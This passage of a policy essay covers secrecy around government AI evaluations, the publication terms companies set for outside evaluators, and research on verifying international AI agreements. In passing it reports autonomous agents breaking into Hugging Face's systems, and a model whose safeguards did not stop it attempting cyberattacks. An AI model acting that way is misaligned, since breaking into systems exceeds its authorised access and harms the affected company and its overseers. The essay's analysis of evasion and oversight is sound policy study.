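These centres would, however, depend on the Defense Department, which sponsors them and also contains the NSA. They could catch technical errors, but like JASON's members, they might be unable to tell the public about an error that the agency refused to correct. The Federation's other proposal, that NIST publish the criteria for becoming a "trusted partner", would do more for outsiders. The order gives no criteria, and early access to a powerful model could be worth a lot to a company.

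Hickok, who leads the advocacy group Center for AI and Digital Policy, pointed out that the order does not even require an unclassified summary for Congress. She also doubted that foreign governments would trust an American intelligence agency to certify AI systems for them. The NATO allies' lukewarm response to American charges of Soviet treaty violations in 1984 supports her doubt.

### What a published result gives an attacker

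The Kimi K3 report shows why officials might hesitate to publish. The two institutes tested the model with ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. It measures how far a model gets in turning each of 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, into a working attack. The institutes also had the model attack a simulated company network of about 20 computers, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

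| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models, average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | Not stated in the text |
| Flaws used to run any code the attacker wants | Not stated in the text | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Average progress in a 32-step network attack | Step 11 | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |

Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. Its developer planned to let anyone download the model by 27 July, four days after the report came out. A criminal looking for a free hacking tool could learn from two governments that Kimi K3 was better than GLM-5.2 and would attempt attacks.

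The criminal could also have learned this by running ExploitBench, so the report mainly saved the criminal time. Defenders learned from the same page that a downloadable model could sometimes break into a small, weakly defended network on its own, once someone gave it initial access. This trade-off seems reasonable, since everyone was about to have the model.

Outsiders cannot test an unreleased model, so a government report might be their only evidence of what it can do. But a detailed report could also help attackers. Anthropic at first gave Mythos to a limited group of organisations so that they could look for weaknesses in their software. A report published during those weeks could have shown attackers where to look before the flaws were fixed, or told thieves which model was worth stealing. This is a strong argument for delaying publication, but it weakens once the developer has released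 the model and software companies have fixed the flaws.

The tasks in a benchmark need longer protection. Hickok opposes the order's secrecy but accepts that classifying the benchmark stops adversaries from working out which exploits the government can detect. A developer could also train a model on published tasks and get a high score that is weak evidence of its general ability. A developer that wanted to stay below the threshold could train its model to fail them. Either would be about as easy as it was for India to hide its nuclear test preparations in 1998 by moving trucks at night.

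None of this gives much reason to hide the statistics. Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best models managed six and seven. One success in ten is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent. Readers can calculate this range because the institutes published the number of attempts, but they can't do the same for the NSA's threshold, which might depend on ten attempts or a thousand.

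Secrecy also carries a security risk. The Congressional Research Service warns that collecting sensitive model details in federal systems could make those systems a target.

### The British institute

Britain's AISI shows how much a government institute can publish while working closely with security agencies. In July 2026 it published its own cyber results for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro and described the two types of test it had used: short tasks at four levels of difficulty and long attacks on simulated networks. According to Transformer, AISI's interim director had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA.

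The institute also withholds information. In an earlier round of tests, UK AISI's *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI* identified the models only by colours, such as Red and Purple. Readers could see how much the models differed but could not hold a particular company accountable for its model's results. Companies sometimes publish the institute's findings themselves. Transformer reported that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by CAISI. CAISI may have found some that the companies did not mention.

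Money probably explains part of the difference. Transformer put CAISI's 2026 funds at about $15 million, including half of a $10 million loan received over two years, and the British institute's at almost six times that. The Associated Press counted only CAISI's regular $10 million a year and called it about an eighth of the British budget. Both comparisons imply that Britain spends roughly $80 million to $90 million. The British institute also has over three times as many staff as CAISI. A bill in the House of Representatives would raise CAISI's funding to $20 million and establish it in law, making it harder for an administration to close.

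But a larger budget would not by itself restore publication. CAISI wrote a 21-page report on GLM-5.2 with the money it had, so it could presumably have written one on an American model if officials had let it. Like CAISI, the British institute has no power to force companies to cooperate, and its advantage seems to be that its government lets it publish.

### What companies let evaluators publish

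Private evaluators could fill some of the gap, but only if the companies give them access. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that external evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed days later that they should have "editorial independence".

In October Reuters reported that both companies had been seeking much more control than this. Two people familiar with the talks said that as recently as 5 October, the companies wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators working on their premises could publish. They feared that trade secrets would reach competitors. One proposal was for company employees to watch the evaluators at work, and another would have barred evaluators from working at two companies at once.

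Anthropic replied that the report did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and publications, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators while the two sides got to know each other. OpenAI said it did not seek to approve the full text of reports. It redacts confidential information, and evaluators may disclose whether it has made major redactions. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had apparently progressed.

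The fear of leaks is reasonable, since details of how a company trains a model may be worth billions, but the same details can show whether the model is dangerous. One contract already in use, which Reuters saw, bars evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Anthropic's approval rule for new evaluators is also stricter than the light prepublication review for researchers who use data from the test-ban monitoring network.

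After OpenAI's autonomous agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI let two non-profit groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate. The groups planned to spend two days at OpenAI but needed six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. OpenAI removed non-public information from their report, and the investigators changed its structure, emphasis and tone in response to the company's comments.

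METR and Redwood stood by their findings and said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. They also admitted that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting evaluators had influenced how they drafted and edited the report. The agencies that controlled access to seismic and satellite data had similar influence over academics, whether or not the agencies used it.

Transcripts matter because an agent can get a good final score despite making serious mistakes. Sayash Kapoor, who studies AI evaluation, gave the Associated Press the example of an agent that books a flight. The booking might pass a check even though the full record of the agent's steps shows an enormous error.

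The White House did not settle what evaluators may publish. A one-page accord that Trump and leading AI executives signed in late September included independent evaluation without specifying how it should work. In early December the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have board committees review their compliance by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). CNA lists no milestone for publishing the auditors' findings.

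### The position in December 2026

CAISI is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, because the president prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". NIST probably changed the name around the end of September. It last edited its general AI page, now called *Super intelligence*, on 30 September, and news reports were using the centre's new name by 12 October.

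The centre has had no permanent leader since July. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, and the Commerce Department gave no reason, according to the Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026). Khanna's letter says the White House also forced Fall out, but elsewhere calls his departure a resignation. Arvind Raman, NIST's director, took over as acting head. He still held both jobs in November, when the Associated Press examined the centre in a report carried by the Mexican broadcaster N+.

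The centre is officially still part of NIST, and its mandate on NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* is still to lead "unclassified evaluations". In practice, the White House has taken more control. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relays a report that three senior staff would move there and work under Kratsios and Cairncross. Cairncross would then supervise people whose reports he is said to have helped stop.

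A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department for the change. Some supporters think being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Critics fear that officials could alter or suppress findings that embarrass the industry. In October Trump also put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force to coordinate AI policy. Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, told the Associated Press that such appointments present AI safety as a national security matter that requires secrecy, at the expense of privacy and consumer protection.

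By mid-November the centre had resumed or continued some publishing, but its assessments of new American models remained out of public view. It had issued guidance on preparing for and responding to incidents during AI training and testing, and NIST put this guidance at the top of its news list. The newest assessment of a particular model on that list was still the July joint report on Kimi K3, which UK AISI and CAISI had last updated on 12 August. The Associated Press's statement that the centre had stopped publishing its research is therefore too broad.

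## AI verification research: who pays and what can be published

The halt to CAISI's reports had little direct effect on AI verification research, because most published work comes from outside government. The main centres for this research are RAND, the AI Governance Initiative at Oxford University, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that studies catastrophic risks from AI. Two small companies, Amodo and Lucid Computing, build and test equipment. The Safe AI Forum, another non-profit, brings Chinese and Western researchers together.

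The field is young, and its main publications are surveys of what might work. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), Scher and Thiergart thought that governments could soon check many kinds of agreement if they allowed physical inspections, but that most technical methods still needed years of research. In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), Oxford researchers concluded that governments could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Their scheme would put simple monitoring hardware in data centres and send the records to a separate data centre that both sides had checked. They were less hopeful about verifying rules on AI in weapons and other mobile devices, because few governments would accept detailed inspection of those.

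*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of verification. The three technical layers are security features inside AI chips, taps on the network between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. A full version of any layer could verify compliance by itself, so a cheater would have to defeat all six. But Baker and colleagues think a determined state could probably get around the technical layers until researchers make much more progress. They list unsolved research problems only for those three layers, partly because their study was unclassified. The public therefore knows less about what intelligence agencies could contribute than about what network taps could.

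The newest large publication is *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), by 12 Chinese and Western authors. It discusses three approaches, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure, and how the United States and China could do research on verification that both would trust.

Few people do this work. In August, *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026) described "a small group of engineers". The MIRI survey, the six-layer paper and the November paper have 19 different authors in total. If the Oxford group, the two companies and people who publish less are included, perhaps 50 to 150 people work mainly on AI verification, though this is a guess. That number would make the field about as small as the community of outside analysts who study satellite images of missile sites.

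Nobody seems to have published a full account of who funds AI verification research. MIRI is funded mostly by donations, and private donors probably support much of the other non-profit work. Governments have also provided some funding. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, a post by Amodo, one of the companies in the field, reports that Lucid is testing verification equipment on racks of AI servers while a government-funded "red team" tries to defeat it. The red team controls the test plan and publishes its results, including the failures. If this is accurate, the arrangement is a good model for an agency that wants to pay for research without controlling what the public learns.

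### The request of July 2026

According to Amodo, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government on 28 July 2026 to support work on tools for deliberately slowing the automated development of AI. Supporters called this "Pacing the Frontier". Amodo would benefit from such funding. Its post compares the task with Vela.

The request doesn't seem to have led to a government research programme by early December. In September Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators permanently inside AI companies, which he thought would make voluntary agreements between companies easier to verify. The last of his three steps was coordination with other governments, but *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, in The Indian Express, reported that he also wanted tighter controls on chip exports to China.

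Later that month, Trump and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and open a channel for reporting incidents. Neither includes any means of verification (*Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, War on the Rocks, 2026). In October, more than two dozen researchers proposed pausing the training of new frontier models for about ten years, during which factories would make only chips that can run existing models. But both governments had refused to slow AI through regulation, according to Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*.

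Congress may be more willing to act after the November elections, in which Democrats won at least 250 House seats and 56 Senate seats. Wiblin notes in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that Trump strongly opposes slowing AI and that overriding his veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Funding for verification research should be easier to pass than binding limits on AI, because Congress could add it to a spending bill that the president wants to sign.

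### Checking a random sample

Suppose a country promises that its data centres will run only AI models that have passed certain tests. Inspectors could check this by reading every record of what the chips did, but they would also see the models and the users' private messages. MIRI's Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, proposes a way to check the records without reading them:

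1. Simple devices called network taps copy the data that pass between the data centre's servers.
2. Each tap turns every stretch of data into a hash, a short string of characters that serves as a fingerprint. Any change to the data produces a different hash, and nobody can work backwards from the hash to the data. The tap signs the hash with a secret key and sends it to the inspecting country. The owner keeps the data.
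3. Later, the inspecting country chooses some of the records at random.
4. The owner loads those records into a guarded set of computers with no outside connection, which check that the records match the hashes.
5. The computers repeat the recorded work from the same inputs and compare the results.
6. They release only an answer in a form that both countries agreed in advance, such as pass or fail.

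The computers in steps 4 to 6 are the hard part because both sides must trust them. Scher and Thiergart call this a "tall order". Cankaya proposes repeating the critical calculations on computers from different suppliers, so that each country can rely on chips it made itself and compare the answers.

Sampling works because a large violation leaves many false records. Suppose 100 segments of the work are false and the inspecting country checks each segment with a probability of 1 per cent. The chance of missing any one of them is 0.99, and the chance of missing all 100 is 0.99^100, or about 0.37. The chance of catching at least one is therefore

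1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63

or about 63 per cent. With 300 false segments it would be 95 per cent, but with ten it would be less than 10 per cent. The method is much better at catching a long secret training run than a brief misuse.

These figures assume that repeating the work always exposes a false segment. If it exposed one only half the time, the chance of catching at least one of the 100 would fall to 39 per cent. Researchers therefore need to know how reliable the comparison is, especially because AI chips can give slightly different numbers when they run the same model twice.

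The owner can know the whole procedure, including the 1 per cent sampling rate, and still be unable to defeat it. The inspecting country already has the hashes when it chooses the sample, so the owner cannot then replace a false record. The owner also cannot predict which segments will be checked. If it could, it would put all 100 false segments among the unchecked records, and the chance of detection would fall from 63 per cent to zero.

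| Information | When it can be public | What a cheater could do with it earlier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Design of the taps and the software | From the start | Practise attacks on a copy |
| Share of records checked | From the start | Estimate the risk of being caught |
| Random choices | Once the owner can no longer change the records | Keep only the chosen records honest |
| Keys that sign the hashes | Never | Forge records |
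| Model weights, training data and users' messages | Never, unless the owner agrees | Steal the model or spy on users |
| Newly found security flaws | After repair | Defeat the taps |

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them has the model. The main danger to them comes from the inspecting country, not the owner.

Keeping the design of the taps secret would achieve little, because the taps would sit inside the owner's building. Secrecy would mostly stop other engineers from finding weaknesses. Cankaya acknowledges that a state could rehearse attacks on a copy of the system, but it would have to find a flaw that public testing had missed.

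A data centre that follows the rules will still sometimes fail a check, for instance because a cosmic ray has changed one digit in a chip's memory. Cankaya expects a verification system to screen millions of pieces of work a day. If one in 100,000 checks failed because of innocent faults, a million checks a day would produce ten false alarms, and a cheater could claim that a real violation was another of them. Public tests of how often equipment fails when nobody is cheating, and in what way, would make this excuse less convincing. Outsiders studying the 1979 flash still lack a record of this kind.

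### Looking from outside

Sampling cannot reveal a data centre that the owner has hidden. To find one, a government needs satellites, informants or records of where AI chips have gone. Scher and Thiergart prefer to track the chips, because only a few companies make them and one large training run could be split across many small data centres.

Satellites might miss such a site because it could use relatively little power. Scher and Thiergart give 5,000 chips as an example of a group that could join a shared run. If each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, the group would use about 7 megawatts, no more than a medium-sized factory. The largest AI data centres need hundreds of megawatts. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images only as a supplement to their six layers of verification.

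The case for secrecy is stronger for finding hidden sites than for sampling, because a site's owner decides what is visible from outside. If an agency revealed that it had recognised a hidden site by its electrical transformers, the next builder could put them indoors, much as India hid its test preparations in 1998. If an informant reported the site, publishing the evidence could get the informant killed.

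Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, publicly tracks large data centres using satellite images, building permits and company announcements. It estimates a site's power from the cooling equipment, which indicates power use because almost all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. A builder could hide the coolers under a roof, but the site would still have to release the heat.

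Epoch mostly finds sites that nobody is trying to hide. Its estimates could still help verify an agreement, because a government that declared 20 large sites when the public could see 25 would have to explain the difference. The estimates cannot show whether the chips inside are training a new model or answering users' questions. They also depend on companies continuing to sell satellite images. In 2026 Planet withheld new images of the Gulf states, where developers are building some very large AI data centres.

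### AI Forge

AI Forge is an example of how American security agencies pay for open AI research at universities. DARPA, the Pentagon agency that started Vela when it was called ARPA, developed the programme with the National Science Foundation (NSF) and CAISI. It covers AI interpretability, AI control and adversarial robustness. It does not cover checking international agreements, but a programme for AI verification might have similar terms.

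Riverside Research, a non-profit, handles the applications and contracts. A Governing Council selects which teams present their ideas, then chooses the winners. The programme's website, AI Forge, lists 13 government sponsors, all of them military or intelligence bodies except NSF and CAISI.

Universities had little visible part in choosing the research questions. DARPA's *AI Forge*, the programme's research agenda, grew out of a January 2026 workshop with eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies. DARPA plans to update the agenda every six months. It has published the whole document, so academics can at least see and criticise what the sponsors want.

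The terms for publication look fairly open. The work must qualify as fundamental research, which the 1985 presidential directive protects from most restrictions, and teams should release their products under a licence that lets anyone use them. The website's answers to applicants do not cover whether sponsors may review papers before publication. That depends on the contracts, and a clause requiring a sponsor's approval could make publication much less open.

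The rules on who may take part are stricter. Only US citizens and permanent residents may lead or co-lead a project. Other foreign researchers may work on one, even as technical lead, but every foreign participant, including permanent residents, must submit a written justification and identity documents. The sponsors must approve each foreign participant before the team presents its idea. Each university may submit only one proposal per round, and national laboratories may not take part.

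Each AI Forge project lasts 12 months and could receive up to $1.5 million in the first round, with computing power paid for separately. That maximum is more than six times the average grant from the Air Force's seismology programme of the 1990s, before adjusting for inflation. But AI Forge could prove as unreliable a source of money as that programme, because new rounds every six months would make funding steadier only if a good team could expect to win again.

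In late August the website listed 129 participating institutions but no active projects or published results. DARPA's page still listed no awards in late October. Institutions are clearly interested, but it is too early to tell whether the sponsors will interfere with the researchers' work.

### Publication by default

A government that funds AI verification research could let researchers publish everything except a short list of secrets. The list might contain intelligence sources and the items in the table above that must stay secret. The funding agency would have to name the exceptions before the work began, as the 1985 directive requires for classification, and say when each exception ends.

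Project Vela, the US program to detect nuclear tests, is the best precedent for publishing AI verification research. The Air Force Technical Applications Center (AFTAC) kept its own stations and reports secret, but university seismologists could publish, and their work eventually corrected the official estimates of Soviet nuclear test yields.

One objection to open publication is that it helps cheaters. Researchers in the field take this seriously, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) warns that such research "could serve as a guide for evaders". The nuclear comparison is weak here because muffling an explosion required an enormous cavity, whereas a software trick that defeats a network tap might take almost no effort to copy. A state could also test the trick in private as often as it liked.

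Delaying publication of a particular flaw until engineers have fixed it is reasonable, and is common practice in computer security. Restricting the whole subject is hard to justify, because a hostile intelligence service could still find the flaw. The delay could be long if thousands of installed devices needed new parts. Somebody would also have to judge each case, and an official who is blamed for leaks but not for secrecy will usually choose secrecy. A fixed time limit, with a written reason for any extension, would reduce that problem.

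### A civilian manager for security money

Some of the money for AI verification will probably come from defence and intelligence budgets. A civilian agency such as NSF could still choose the projects and run the grants.

The historical evidence that civilian management keeps research open is mixed. The Pentagon and Sweden's defence research institute both allowed open publication, while officials reportedly stopped the reports of CAISI, a civilian office. It seems to matter more whether the contract lets the sponsor block a paper. Civilian management did help when the work depended on foreign cooperation, as with Vela's worldwide seismograph network.

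A civilian manager might also choose different research questions. Under Pentagon management, seismologists neglected the regional waves that mattered most for verifying a complete nuclear test ban. An AI programme run for intelligence agencies could similarly favour ways to watch a rival secretly over equipment the rival might agree to install.

Security agencies would lose some control over what they got for their money, and they might respond by paying less. They also know things that NSF does not, such as how a foreign service would tamper with a chip. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, similarly argued in November that outside groups that test AI models lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. His bill would have the NSA review powerful models for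 30 days before release, with a possible 30-day extension, and developers would generally have to follow its recommendations before releasing them. His argument is a good reason to let cleared experts attack verification equipment, but not to let their agency award the grants or approve the papers.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) repeats Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison's point that governments led the development of nuclear weapons, while companies are leading the development of AI. The US government owned the bombs whose seismic waves American scientists studied. Neither NSF nor the Pentagon owns the most advanced AI models, so researchers funded by either would need a company's permission to work with them. A confidentiality contract with the company could then stop them from publishing a result in a journal, even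 if the government wanted it published.

### Open and cleared reviews of the same question

Before relying on a verification method, a government could ask two panels whether it works. One would use only public information and publish everything. The other, whose members would have security clearances, would also see the intelligence and would have to state publicly whether the secret evidence changed the answer.

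The closest precedent for AI verification research is the Office of Technology Assessment's 1988 report on the yields of Soviet nuclear tests, a public study that drew on experts inside and outside government. The main reviews of the 1979 Vela flash all relied on secret data, so outsiders could not compare their reasoning when they disagreed.

Two panels cost more than one, and AI verification has few experts to fill them. Anyone who joined the cleared panel might have to submit later papers for government review, as many members of the JASON group presumably do. If ten leading researchers joined, open research could lose up to a fifth of its independent researchers, based on the lowest estimate of the field's size.

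The arrangement would also fail when it was needed most, which is when secret evidence changed the cleared panel's mind. The public would have to either trust the panel or ignore it. The disagreement could also reveal to a rival that the agency knew about a weakness. Still, a public statement that the evidence had changed the panel's view would have been more than outsiders got for many years after 1979.

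AI also changes faster than the nuclear programmes did. Three congressional committees could wait for a full study of seismology because the geology would not change in the meantime. A new generation of chips or a new way of dividing up a training run could make a review of AI verification out of date within months. Standing panels would be quicker than new ones, particularly since security clearances can take a long time.

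Expert panels could not decide how much uncertainty a government should accept. Daley (2026) recalls in *Proving the Negative* that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a complete test ban and the United States wanted seven. Neither number came from seismology. Expert reviewers of AI verification could estimate that a government had a 63 per cent chance of catching a violation, but they could not determine whether that was high enough.

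### Research with Chinese scientists

An American method for checking China's compliance will be of little use if Chinese engineers do not trust it. Scientists from both Cold War blocs worked together for almost 20 years on the data system later adopted in the 1996 test-ban treaty. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) compares several areas and finds verification methods particularly suitable for international cooperation.

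U.S. and Chinese researchers already have some contact. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* describes a March 2026 meeting at Fudan University where Safe AI Forum researchers and Chinese scholars compared their countries' rules for advanced AI. The November paper by Shih and colleagues went further and discussed joint technical research. But giving a rival's engineers access to a data centre is harder than writing a paper together.

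The best objection to cooperation is that it would leak secrets, and this risk may be worse for AI than it was for nuclear testing. Daley argues that better AI analysis makes it easier to detect violations, but also to infer things the other side never meant to reveal. A later AI system might be able to learn a great deal about how a company trains its models from a power record that looks harmless now. He also points out that some nuclear agreements depended on both sides accepting rough equality. A country that expects its lead in AI to become permanent has much less reason to help a rival with verification.

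Finding the right partner may also be hard. According to Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, China has no central body for AI safety, and many of its best technical experts work in private institutes that cannot demand access to companies' models.

"AI safety in parallel" (Carnegie Endowment, 2026) proposes a more modest plan, in which each country would do its own safety work without waiting for a binding agreement. This would leak less information, but methods developed separately might not be acceptable to both governments, just as neither delegation accepted the other's seismic formula in 1959.

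Cankaya's design suggests a compromise, because it already assumes that neither country will trust the other's chips. American and Chinese engineers could agree on a public specification, build their own taps, and then try to break each other's. They could use an old model that anyone can download, so neither side would have to expose a valuable one. Lawfare describes a small step in this direction, in which the non-profit OpenMined, Britain's AI Security Institute and Anthropic demonstrated how two parties can inspect the code for a check before running it. Code has an advantage over a human inspector because it stores only the information its designers choose.

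American security agencies would have difficulty paying for such an experiment, given AI Forge's rules on foreign researchers and the Department of War's ban on funding fundamental research with listed Chinese institutions. Unless those rules change, the money would have to come from a civilian agency, a private donor or another government.
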